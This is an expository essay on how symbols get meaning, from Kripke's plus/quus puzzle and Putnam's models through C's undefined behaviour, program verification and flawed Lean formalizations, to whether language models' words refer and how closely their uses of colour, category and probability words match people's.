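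You might appeal to a general rule. Schoolchildren learn that to add two heaps of marbles, they should put them together and count the result. The sceptic answers that you have only ever counted finitely many heaps, so perhaps by "count" you meant *quount*, which is the same as counting unless one of the heaps has 57 marbles or more, and then gives 5. You could also cite the equations that define addition:

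x + 0 = x

x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

Quus doesn't satisfy the first one for every x, since 68 quus 0 is 5. But you have also applied the word "every" only finitely many times, so the sceptic can reinterpret it in the same way. He claims that even if you remembered everything you had ever done or thought, you would find no fact that settled what you meant.

Many people reply that you were always disposed to answer 125, and would have done so had anyone asked you last year. Kripke objected that nobody has dispositions for all numbers, since some are so long that we would die before we finished reading them. Besides, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry means addition but gets it wrong, and we couldn't say this if he meant whatever function his answers fit. Kripke also thought that the reply leaves out what you *ought* to say to be faithful to what you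 meant. The reply does rule out quus, because you would have said 125, but it doesn't rule out a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long for anyone to read.

David Lewis answered the sceptic differently in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He held that some properties and functions are more *natural* than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, and that other things being equal we mean the more natural one. Adding continues in the same way when the numbers get large, whereas "quadding" changes. Kripke had already rejected an appeal to simplicity, because choosing the simplest hypothesis makes sense only if there is some fact for the hypotheses to be about. But Lewis thought that naturalness partly *makes* it the case that we mean addition, rather than being evidence of some further fact. The proposal is persuasive for plus and quus,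 where almost everyone can see which function is the odd one, but it requires us to accept that functions are natural or unnatural whatever anybody thinks of them.

A third reply is that meaning addition by "plus" is a state we can't explain in terms of anything else. Kripke called this reply desperate because it leaves mysterious how a state of a finite mind could determine infinitely many answers. In "The Rule-Following Considerations" (1989), Paul Boghossian answered that nobody has shown that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of another sort, and he is right that the sceptic assumes they must. Still, the reply doesn't explain how one person could know that another is in the same state.

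Kripke found a different answer to the sceptic in Wittgenstein. We say that a child means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we treat her other answers as mistakes. If she insisted that 68 + 57 is 5, we would stop trusting her arithmetic. This account describes well how people recognise that they mean the same thing by a symbol. It doesn't refute the sceptic, because a community has also given only finitely many answers, and he can ask whether the community means plus or quus.

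### Putnam's models and Lewis's answer

In "Models and Reality" (1980), Putnam drew a more general conclusion from results like Skolem's. He began with set theory, in which one can prove that there are uncountably many real numbers, meaning more than there are whole numbers. But a theorem of Skolem and Leopold Löwenheim shows that if a first-order theory with an ordinary vocabulary has an infinite interpretation, it has one with only as many objects as there are whole numbers. The sentence "There are uncountably many real numbers" is still true in such an interpretation of set theory, because the interpretation contains no function that pairs off its "real numbers" with its whole numbers, although such a function exists outside it.

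Putnam argued that scientific theories have the same problem. Even a complete theory of the world that agreed with every possible observation would have many interpretations, and nothing in the theory could determine which one we had in mind. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he showed how to construct some of these interpretations by swapping objects. Let "the moon" stand for the earth and "the earth" for the moon. Call the earth and the moon each other's counterparts, and let everything else be its own counterpart. Then let "x is smaller than y" be true if x's counterpart is smaller than y's. "The moon is smaller than the earth" is true in the same circumstances as before, although neither name stands for its usual object. If we adjust all the other words in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value.

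Putnam objected to the obvious answer, which is that people have seen the moon, and a chain of causes connects their word "moon" with the moon and not with the earth. He had proposed such an account himself for "water", but he now argued that a theory of causes is just more theory, and that "cause" has as many interpretations as any other word.

Lewis replied in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) that this confuses matching words with their causes and making the sentence "Words refer to their causes" come out true. If a word refers to what causes people to use it, then an interpretation that matches the word with something else is wrong, even if it also reinterprets "cause" so that the sentence comes out true. Similarly, redefining the word "shape" wouldn't make the wrong key open a lock.

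Lewis's reply succeeds against Putnam's objection, but he still had to explain what connects words with things, and he again relied on naturalness. Being smaller than something is a more natural relation than having a smaller counterpart, so it is a more eligible meaning for "smaller". Pure mathematics is more difficult, because nobody has physical contact with an uncountable set. It is also less obvious that "every collection" has one natural meaning than that "moon" does.

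Putnam concluded instead that if we knew everything about how people use a language, we would not still have to ask how to interpret it. If understanding mathematical sentences consists in knowing how to use and prove them, then people who use them in the same way understand them in the same way, and there is no further fact about what they mean.

### What two users can rely on

Most of these arguments concern how one person's symbols get their meaning. Formal rules are more helpful for deciding whether two people mean the same thing. Suppose that Anna and Ben each have a word for "or", written "or_A" and "or_B". Both accept the usual rules and apply them to all sentences, including each other's. By Ben's rule, "p or_B q" follows from p alone, and also from q alone. By Anna's rule for reasoning from an "or" sentence, whatever follows from each part follows from the whole. So she can infer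 "p or_B q" from "p or_A q", and by the same argument Ben can infer "p or_A q" from "p or_B q".

No interpretation that fits the rules can now make one of these sentences true and the other false. As the philosopher Vann McGee pointed out, this result depends on treating the rules as open-ended, so that they continue to apply when the language gains new words. The argument shows that Anna and Ben can't differ from each other over "or" as long as they reason with one another's sentences. It doesn't solve Carnap's problem, because both words could still share a deviant interpretation.

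The philosopher Charles Parsons used a similar argument for numbers in "The Uniqueness of the Natural Numbers" (1990). Suppose Ben's numbers might include one like c, beyond all of Anna's. If Ben accepts induction for any property he comes to understand, he must accept it for "has a partner among Anna's numbers", where the partners are matched as in Dedekind's proof. His zero has a partner, and if one of his numbers has a partner, so does the next. By induction, all of them do, including c, so he has no numbers beyond hers. A third person could interpret the whole conversation so that both had the same extra numbers, but Anna and Ben would still agree.

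Both arguments assume that Anna and Ben take each other's words at face value and apply the rules to new cases in the same way. No rule can guarantee this, because they would have to apply that rule in the same way too. Church knew that a formal language depends on such assumptions. He had to explain his notation in English, and he noted that people must learn part of a first language by example and imitation before anyone can teach them the rest by rules. He also assumed that we can tell whether two marks on paper are the same symbol.

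Russell thought that logic was the only subject people could discuss if they insisted on identical meanings. Even in logic, they depend on having learned to apply the symbols to new cases in the same way. But they can trace a difference in meaning more easily than the cook and his guest can. If a pupil thinks that "plus" means quus, he will sooner or later write 5 where his teacher writes 125, and the two can check the calculation line by line to find the step where they disagree.

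## Does a program mean the same thing to every machine and reader?

At least three things might count as the meaning of a program: what the published standard for the language specifies, what a particular machine does, and what the programmer wanted. We still have to choose among these even though a computer seems to remove a worry that teachers have about pupils. A teacher can trust a pupil's arithmetic only if the pupil applies the rules to new cases as the teacher does, whereas a computer carries out the rules of a programming language in the same way every time.

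Suppose a teacher wants the average of two marks and writes, in the programming language C:

a + b / 2

In C, division comes before addition, so for marks of 60 and 80 the machine gives 100. The standard requires this result, but the teacher wanted the average, 70.

### What three lines of code do

Logicians give a formula a meaning by interpreting its symbols. Computer scientists do something similar for programs, which they call *formal semantics*. One simple kind describes each instruction by how it changes the *state*, the values that the variables have at a given moment. Here are three lines of C:

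x = 5;

y = x + 2;

x = x * y;

Such a line gives the variable on the left the value that the right-hand side has in the current state, and leaves everything else unchanged. After the first line, x is 5. After the second, x is 5 and y is 7. After the third, x is 35 and y is still 7. The meaning of the whole program is a function that takes any starting state to one in which x is 35, y is 7 and all other variables are unchanged. A program that set x to 35 and y to 7 directly would have the same meaning in this sense, even though its steps are different.

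Someone who knew algebra but not C might read the third line as an equation, and a false one, since 5 isn't 5 times 7. In the 1960s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned against making programming languages look like ordinary notation, because he thought familiar words and characters would mislead a reader who understood the problem but knew nothing of programming.

### One more than the largest number

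The rule for these lines works only if "x + 2" always has a value, and in C it doesn't. On most machines, C stores an ordinary whole number in 32 binary digits, which have room for the numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Take any such number x and consider this test:

x + 1 > x

In arithmetic, the test x + 1 > x is true for every x. But many machines add like a car's mileage counter, so adding one to the largest number gives the smallest. On those machines, the test is false for the largest number, 2,147,483,647, and true for every other number.

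The C standard leaves *undefined* what happens when a signed number, one that may be negative, becomes too large to store. This means that the standard places no requirements at all on what the program does, not just on the number it produces. A *compiler*, which translates C into a machine's own instructions, may therefore assume that this never happens and replace a test such as `x + 1 > x` with "true". The same line can then give one answer if the machine does the sum and another if the compiler has removed it, and both results comply with the standard. Like plus and quus, the two readings agree on every number most people would think of trying.

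A programmer who knows that his machine wraps round might write "if x + 1 < x, stop" to protect his program from numbers that are too large. The compiler may delete this check and leave the program unprotected, because the check could succeed only in a case that the standard leaves undefined. Comparing x with the largest number before adding avoids the problem. Compiler writers value the freedom that undefined cases give them because it helps them produce faster programs. The designers of Java required numbers to wrap round, so in Java the test is true for the largest number on every machine.

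### What C programmers think C means

Two experts who know the standard can at least agree that the test has no defined answer for the largest x. In 2015, researchers at Cambridge asked C experts about harder cases. They asked what current compilers do with memory and pointers (values that give the location of something in memory), regardless of what the standard permits. *What is C in practice?* (Memarian and Sewell, 2016) reports the 323 responses.

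The outcome was clear for many questions but not for others, such as what happens when a program reads a variable that has not yet received a value. More than four in ten respondents thought this was undefined behaviour, so the compiler could do anything. About a third expected an arbitrary value that would stay the same if the program read it again. Some of the disagreement may have come from the questions themselves. One respondent wrote in *A survey of opinions on the behavior of various C constructs* (2016) that he sometimes had to second-guess what the questioner was asking.

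Memarian, Matthiesen, Lingard and colleagues concluded in *Into the depths of C* that what programmers assume about C and what compilers do had both diverged from the standard and from each other. This makes it harder to settle the meaning of code as Putnam settled the meaning of "elm", by deferring to experts. Putnam could rely on foresters because they agree about which trees are elms, but experts on C sometimes disagree.

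The C standards committee has since settled some matters. C23 requires machines to represent negative numbers the way nearly all of them already did, and in 2025 the International Organization for Standardization published a separate specification with more exact rules for pointers. But signed overflow is still undefined, so "x + 1 > x" has no fixed meaning for the largest x.

### Proving that a program does what it should

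Nobody can test a program on every possible input. *Formal verification* is an attempt to prove mathematically that a program meets its *specification*, a statement of what the program is supposed to do. According to *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct by a method that Robert Floyd later put in general form.

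In *Program Verification*, Robert Boyer and J Moore apply the method to a program that computes factorials. The factorial of 4, written 4!, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24, and 0! is 1. The program starts with A = 1 and N = N₀, the given number. Until N is 0, it repeatedly multiplies A by N and then subtracts 1 from N. For 4, A takes the values 1, 4, 12, 24 and 24 as N falls from 4 to 0.

To prove that this always works, we look for a statement that is true at the start of every round:

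A × N! = N₀!

The equation A × N! = N₀! is true at first, because A is 1 and N is N₀. Each round keeps it true, because (N × A) × (N − 1)! equals A × N!. When the program stops, N is 0 and 0! is 1, so A must be N₀! for any whole number N₀ from 0 upwards. We still have to show that the program stops, which it does because N falls by 1 each round until it reaches 0.

The proof assumes that numbers can be as large as we like. If we write the program in C with signed 32-bit integers, it works up to 12! (479,001,600). But 13! is more than six billion, which is too large to store, and the C standard no longer defines what the program does.

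A proof can also succeed because the specification requires too little. Suppose we want a program that sorts a list, and we specify only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order. We have to add that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If we left out the number of times, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Even with these additions, someone who sorts letters by sender may expect each sender's letters to stay in date order, which the specification doesn't require.

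In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith describes a program that is supposed to split a number C into factors A and B. If the specification says only that A × B = C, the program may split 14 into 1 and 14. If we rule out 1, it may answer −1 and −14. If we require both factors to be greater than 1, no program can meet the specification when C is 13, so we must also decide what the program should do with prime numbers.

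A specification is also a formal text that somebody wrote, and it can contain mistakes just as a program can. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call proofs of "correctness" proofs of "relative consistency", since they show only that two descriptions agree. He was thinking of systems whose specifications are about as complicated as their programs. His term seems too weak for sorting, where the program may be hundreds of lines long but the specification is two lines that most people can see are what they want. Smith also granted that trying to construct a proof often reveals mistakes.

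### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon.

Smith used this false alarm to show that even a perfect specification can fail. The designers' *model* of the world, a simplified picture of what might reflect a radar signal, did not include the moon. If they had based a specification on that model and proved that the program met it, the proof would have been valid and the alarm would still have gone off. Simulations might not have helped either, because the people who write them usually leave out the same things.

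Smith thought that no specification can mention everything its author relies on. A customer who orders a refrigerator might specify its temperature, volume and price. He wouldn't think to add that it mustn't throw things across the kitchen when he opens the door, or that it needn't stay cold with a toaster running inside. A human supplier understands both points without being told, but a proof can use only what the specification contains.

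It may also be unclear whose intention counts. In another of Smith's examples, the people want peace, the President thinks peace requires a strong defence, and the defence department thinks a strong defence requires nuclear weapons. At the end of the chain, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. The program may do exactly what the technician intended without doing anything the people wanted.

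### Can anyone verify a program?

The computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that programming is an exact science because we can in principle deduce from a program's text everything it will do. The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this claim in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He agreed that we can prove things about an algorithm, an abstract procedure such as our method for computing factorials. But a program running on a machine is part of a physical system, and we know how physical systems behave only from experience. He concluded that no proof could guarantee what a program will do when it runs.

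Ten verification researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification*, an exchange of letters in the same journal, that Fetzer had attacked a parody of their work. They called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and complained that he had cited no published work that made an absolute guarantee the goal of verification. Fetzer answered that works he had cited by Hoare and Dijkstra contained the idea, if not the exact phrase.

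Other replies dealt with the argument, and the logician Jon Barwise reviewed them in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Bevier, Smith and Young argued that electronic circuits behave so much like their mathematical descriptions that the difference hardly matters, and that verification aims at accurate predictions, as physics does. Dobson and Randell thought that a proof gives us evidence that a program will run correctly but doesn't make it do so.

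Barwise thought that people in program verification sometimes confuse a thing with a mathematical model of it, and that Fetzer was clear about the difference, at least for computers. A theorem about a model applies to the real machine to the extent that the model fits the machine. Usually nobody can prove that the model fits, but the same is true when an engineer calculates whether a bridge will bear a load. Because people design computers to behave like the model, the fit is often better than for most things in nature.

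Barwise's answer is convincing. Fetzer was right that a proof can't rule out a faulty chip, but that doesn't mean the proof is of little use, and Fetzer denied having concluded that it was. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offered a quicker refutation of the claim that verifying a real program is impossible. If a specification is true whatever happens, one step of logic proves that any program meets it. This refutes the claim, but only with a specification that places no requirements on the program, so the proof has no practical value.

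### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Specifications can cause trouble in pure mathematics too. Mathematicians can now write theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the *kernel*, checks every step. But the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. A person still has to judge whether that statement is what the mathematician meant.

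Familiar symbols can mislead in Lean just as they can in C. When Lean subtracts one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another, the answer must also be a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement "(n − 3) + 3 = n" is true in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean it is false for the natural number 2, because the left side is 0 + 3, which is 3. Division by zero also gives 0 in Lean.

Other mistakes make a theorem too easy to prove. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a problem about the smallest number of steps after which a pattern repeats. The Lean version assumed that the pattern did not repeat after any smaller number of steps. But in Lean every pattern counted as repeating after zero steps, so nothing could meet the assumption. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a solver could prove the theorem without showing anything about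 patterns.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched five widely used collections of Lean problems, including their various editions, for such faults. Their software flagged 4,833 possible faults among roughly 10,000 entries and proved that 398 were genuine. Neither number gives an error rate, because many entries are copies of the same problem and half of the proven faults come from one collection. The team also corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the faulty versions, but one solved three of the corrected ones and the other solved two.

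*Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports an audit of 100 statements from a collection of 7,559 that Google DeepMind maintains in Lean. The audit found 14 that did not match the original mathematics. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than they should have been. Fourteen is a minimum, and the rate may be higher for research problems because half of the sample consisted of textbook results and simple test statements.

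The best-known case is Problem 124, one of hundreds that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved when he died in 1996. It is about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers of certain other numbers. In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle proved the Lean version on its own. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on a forum for Lean users, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first check the Lean statement.

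His caution was justified, since Aristotle had proved an easier version, in which 1 counts as a power of every number. Accounts differ on what went wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an error in the translation into Lean. *Formal Conjectures* mentions only an extra assumption in the Lean version, which Aristotle's proof didn't need. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them. So the Lean version may have matched what he wrote in those two papers, though probably not the problem he found interesting.

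Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, often has to decide which version of an unclear problem makes the most sense, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports. The website's statement of Problem 728 was so vague that when an AI system solved one version, nobody could tell whether it was the intended one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how forum members then agreed on what the problem should be, which the AI system also solved. The members could not ask Erdős, so they had to rely on their sense of what a mathematician like him would have wanted to know.

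DeepMind had a similar difficulty when it used another AI system, which wrote proofs in ordinary language, on several hundred Erdős problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that of 200 solutions graded by experts, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". It adds that complete Lean proofs close this gap. Such proofs would expose mistakes in the reasoning, but a system that misreads a problem can still give a valid Lean proof of the wrong statement.

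People can reduce the risk by settling the statement before they look for a proof. OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its Lean proof used a statement already in DeepMind's collection, with only technical changes, so OpenAI could not have chosen a version that suited its proof. The collection's maintainers also run AI provers on it, and treat a surprisingly easy proof as a sign that a statement may be wrong. They have corrected 291 statements so far. Writing a problem in Lean sometimes improves the original. Erdős Problem 978 needed several conditions that nobody had stated, such as that a certain number not be a power of two. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a newer set of 68 conjectures, one of the researchers checked by hand every statement that an AI system had translated.

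### Programming in plain English

Dijkstra argued against programming in ordinary language in the late 1970s, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. Some people had complained that machines carried out instructions to the letter, even when a moment's thought would have revealed an obvious mistake, and they hoped for machines that would understand ordinary language and take over part of the work. Dijkstra replied that this would help only if formal notation were what made it hard to say what we want, and he doubted that it was.

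He thought formal notation makes the work easier because its few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that we can hardly avoid in our native languages. In his view, ordinary language feels natural largely because we can talk nonsense in it without noticing. He pointed out that mathematics progressed slowly while people wrote it in words, and much faster once they had algebraic symbols. The teacher's formula, "(a + b) / 2", supports him in one respect. It leaves no doubt about which average she means or what to divide by what, although "the average of a and b" sounds clearer.

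People now do what Dijkstra called foolish. They describe a program to a language model, which writes the code, and some of them never read it. *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* argues that he would have been wrong to object to this practice, and there are good reasons to agree. The machine still runs code in a formal language, so people can test it, and verify it if they have a specification. Many of the choices that a prompt leaves open don't matter to the person who wrote it, who would have had to make them all in a formal language. That person can also see what the program does and ask for changes.

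Dijkstra's objection still applies to choices that matter and that nobody notices. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a model for a program that removes duplicate customers from his mailing list. The model writes one that treats two entries as duplicates if they have the same name and address. It works on every example he tries, and the list gets shorter, as he expected. But it also removes a father who lives with a son of the same name. If the shopkeeper had written the code himself, he would have had to decide what makes two entries the same customer. The prompt let him skip that decision, and he will probably learn which rule the program uses only if the father complains.

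## Do people and language models mean the same things by their words?

If a student had written the program that removed the father from the shopkeeper's mailing list, we would say that the student and the shopkeeper understood "duplicate" differently. It is less clear that we can say this of a language model, because some philosophers deny that its words mean anything.

### How a model learns to use words

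Before a language model processes text, software breaks it into *tokens*, short strings of characters that need not be whole words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the example of "Jackson", which might become "Ja", "ck" and "son". In the main stage of training, the model receives part of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did come next a little more probable. Later, developers train the model on more specialised examples and on people's judgments of its answers, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text.

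The model turns each token into a vector, like the rows of word counts for "dog" and "cat". In older systems a word had the same vector wherever it occurred. As Grindrod and colleagues explain, current models use *attention*, which repeatedly replaces each vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors around it. "Bat" can therefore end up with one vector in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about cricket.

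A model trained only on text has never walked along Piccadilly or seen anything red. Russell would have compared it to someone who has mastered the physics of light but can't see red. Some models now process pictures, but that doesn't show they are aware of a colour in the way Russell required.

### Is a model more like Luke or the ants?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence to a friend. The trail has no meaning, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel found the proof. Luke's claim is about Peano even though all he knows of him comes from one mistaken sentence he read.

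One reason to think that language models' words don't refer to anything is that they seem to lack *grounding*, a connection between symbols and things. A model trained only on text has never tasted an apple and can't sort apples from oranges. In its training text, the word "apple" appears only among other words, and the way symbols are arranged doesn't determine what they stand for.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply the externalism of Kripke and Putnam to language models. Even if Luke can't tell Peano from Gödel, his word "Peano" refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name leads back to Peano. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history, so a model's lack of contact with apples doesn't show that its word "apple" fails to refer. They don't claim to have proved that it does refer, because whether a model belongs to the community whose words it has learned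 is still an open question. They also leave aside whether the model itself, as a speaker, refers to anything.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already argued in 2021, on externalist grounds, that language models' words refer. But they thought the usual externalist theories were modelled too closely on human beings, and that philosophers would have to revise them before applying them to machines. Mandelkern and Linzen think the usual theories may work without revision.

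Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history isn't enough to determine what it refers to. Every sample of water people have talked about contained oxygen, so the history of "water" leads back to oxygen as well as to H₂O. Something else must explain why the word doesn't refer to oxygen. He considers the suggestion that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, but chemists themselves use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment.

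Ostertag's example resembles Quine's rabbit parts, and it shows that history alone doesn't fix what a community's word refers to. But Luke doesn't have to fix the reference of "water" again when he learns the word. He borrows the reference it already has in his community, however that was fixed. A model that could borrow words wouldn't have to fix their reference either.

The real obstacle may be borrowing a name's reference from other speakers, which on Kripke's account takes an intention to keep that reference. Models may not have intentions. Koch (2025), in *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, argues that a model's design can take the place of the intention. In a later reply to critics, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, he explains that Kripke needed the intention because people are free to use a name for something else, such as an aardvark. A model lacks that freedom because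 its developers built it to keep using words as its training text does.

Mitchell Green calls this strategy needlessly controversial in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025). He thinks sensitivity to grammar is enough for a model's words to refer. Someone who knows that "Mbwa anabweka" is a Swahili sentence and that "mbwa" is its noun can say it without knowing what it means, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Koch replies that even this speaker must intend to utter a Swahili sentence, since a cough that sounds like "go" isn't a use of the word "go".

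*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a position between these. It denies that a model's names are links in a human chain of communication, but holds that the model's output can still have meaning and be true or false in a derivative way.

Koch's account works well for "Peano", which nearly always stands for one man in the texts a model learns from. It works less well for "John Smith". If a model writes a biography that combines facts about three John Smiths, no single chain leads from the name to one of them. But a careless human biographer could make the same mistake, so the example counts against particular outputs, not against the idea that models borrow names.

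### Which bat is stuck in the window?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that nothing a language model writes has a literal meaning. In one of their examples, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, so the meaning of "bat" must depend at least partly on her intention. If a model has no intention when it produces the same sentence, nothing determines which of the two meanings "bat" has.

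They extend the argument to words that don't seem ambiguous. Any string of letters could belong to many possible languages, and a speaker needs some intention or belief about the words to be using a particular one. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car. They accept that such attitudes need not be conscious. For Sita to mean the animal by "bat", it is enough that her concept of the animal leads her to say the word. But they deny that a model has even attitudes of this kind. They say that it has learned only to predict tokens, and that the same type of program can process amino acids or the brain activity of a fish without any sign of which it is processing.

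Attention changes a model's vector for "bat" to fit the context, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right only about the starting vector when they say that it is the same whichever thing the word stands for. If a model writes, "A bat is stuck in the window, so open it at dusk and let it fly out," its internal numbers for "bat" probably differ from those it would have in a story about cricket, and the difference affects what comes next. That difference plays a role quite like the one they give to Sita's concept. The point about fish is weak for a similar reason, since a nerve cell in Sita's brain has no label showing whether its signals began in her eye or her ear. They may still be right that a difference between internal numbers does not amount to an intention.

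Even so, they grant that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what models write. A visitor who asks how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, and reads that the F train goes to West 4th Street, can take the sentence as ordinary English and catch the train. So it is worth asking how often readers go wrong when they take a model's words in their usual sense. Experiments can help answer this, whoever is right about intentions.

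### Comparing colours

Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, matched maps of colours without using the colours' names. They took ratings of how similar pairs of 93 colours look and averaged them within two groups, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They then asked GPT-3.5 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, giving the models only the codes that web designers use for mixtures of red, green and blue light. As a check, they calculated distances between the colours in two standard colour systems, RGB and LAB.

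| Compared with people of typical colour vision | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random matching would get about 1% right. LAB's correlation is nearly as high as GPT-4's, but it matches almost nothing correctly. A correlation can be high if blues are close to other blues, while a correct match requires pairing each blue with its exact counterpart. GPT-4's success therefore doesn't come from a simple calculation of distance in either system. A version of GPT-4 that received coloured patches instead of codes did slightly worse.

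The result concerns two old models and only the average of several hundred people. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 means what we do by "red". The colour-blind group matched the others far less well than GPT-4 did, yet we don't usually say that a colour-blind man means something else by "red" when he talks about a red bus. He knows that he sometimes misjudges which things are red. GPT-4 shares with most people a pattern of relations between colours, but people can share that pattern with one another even on Russell's principles.

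### Robins, penguins and birds

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with people's judgments from 1970s experiments about 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They grouped each model's vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, then measured how well the two groupings agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60 and matched or outperformed models a hundred times its size.

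The models did much worse on *typicality*, which is how good an example something is of its kind. People think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. If a model's vectors reflected this, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin". But for most models, the correlation between closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2.

Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people do but lose finer distinctions. Part of their evidence is a score, given to both the human categories and the models' clusters, that gets worse as the items in a group lie further apart. But they measured the distances between the models' own vectors, and the clustering program works by keeping such distances small, so the human categories were at a disadvantage.

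The finding about typicality is sounder, though it compares people's answers with a model's internal vectors rather than its answers. A model's answers might rank robins as more typical birds than penguins even if its vectors don't show this so simply. The team needed access to the vectors, so they couldn't test GPT-5 or Claude. In any case, two people can disagree about how typical a penguin is and still both call it a bird.

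### How likely is "possible"?

Words for probability are a better test, since people act on them. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with people about some of these words but not others. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 among the newest. They asked each model ten times to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, and compared the results with averages from twenty older studies of people.

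On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and they agreed with people about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other expressions higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. But people are split over "possible", with some answering near 0 and others near 50. If a quarter of them said 0 and the rest said 50, their average would be 37.5, though nobody gave that answer. The models may agree with the people who answer near 50.

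The gap for "likely" and "unlikely" is smaller, with the models' numbers about five points higher per word. People's averages for the two words add up to 85, and the models' to nearly 96. The sum would be 100 for someone who treated the words as exact opposites. If a chatbot says that side effects are unlikely, a patient may take the risk to be slightly lower than the number the model would give for that word. But we can't assume that the model was representing a number when it wrote "unlikely" in a medical answer. Petridis and colleagues asked about the words on their own, and they cite an earlier experiment in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it was attached to a statement they treated as true. People did this too, but much less.

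In another test, each model turned a number into a word and later turned its own word back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Always answering 50, whatever the word, would give an average error of 25 points. GPT-5.4 nano and three small open models did worse than that, so some models have no stable usage for a reader to learn.

### When is translation guaranteed?

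These experiments compare particular models with particular people. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked more generally when we can be certain that one mind's concepts can be translated into another's. They start from a problem they associate with Quine, which is that two theories can make all the same predictions but have quite different inner workings.

They imagine Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both assign the same probabilities to what they will observe, but they explain the observations with different *latent variables*, hidden quantities such as the temperature of a gas. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers, whatever variable he uses.

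Suppose the observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. The first, *mediation*, is that Λ makes the parts independent, so that once we know Λ, one part tells us nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second, *redundancy*, is that we can recover Λ from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's variable also makes the parts independent. It must then determine Alice's variable. Given the value of Bob's variable, let *p* be the probability that Alice's has a certain value, *v*. We can calculate her variable from either part alone, so each calculation gives *v* with probability *p*. Since the parts are now independent, both calculations give *v* with probability *p* × *p*. But the two calculations always agree, so this probability is also *p*. A number equals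 its own square only if it is 0 or 1, so Bob's variable determines whether Alice's has the value *v*.

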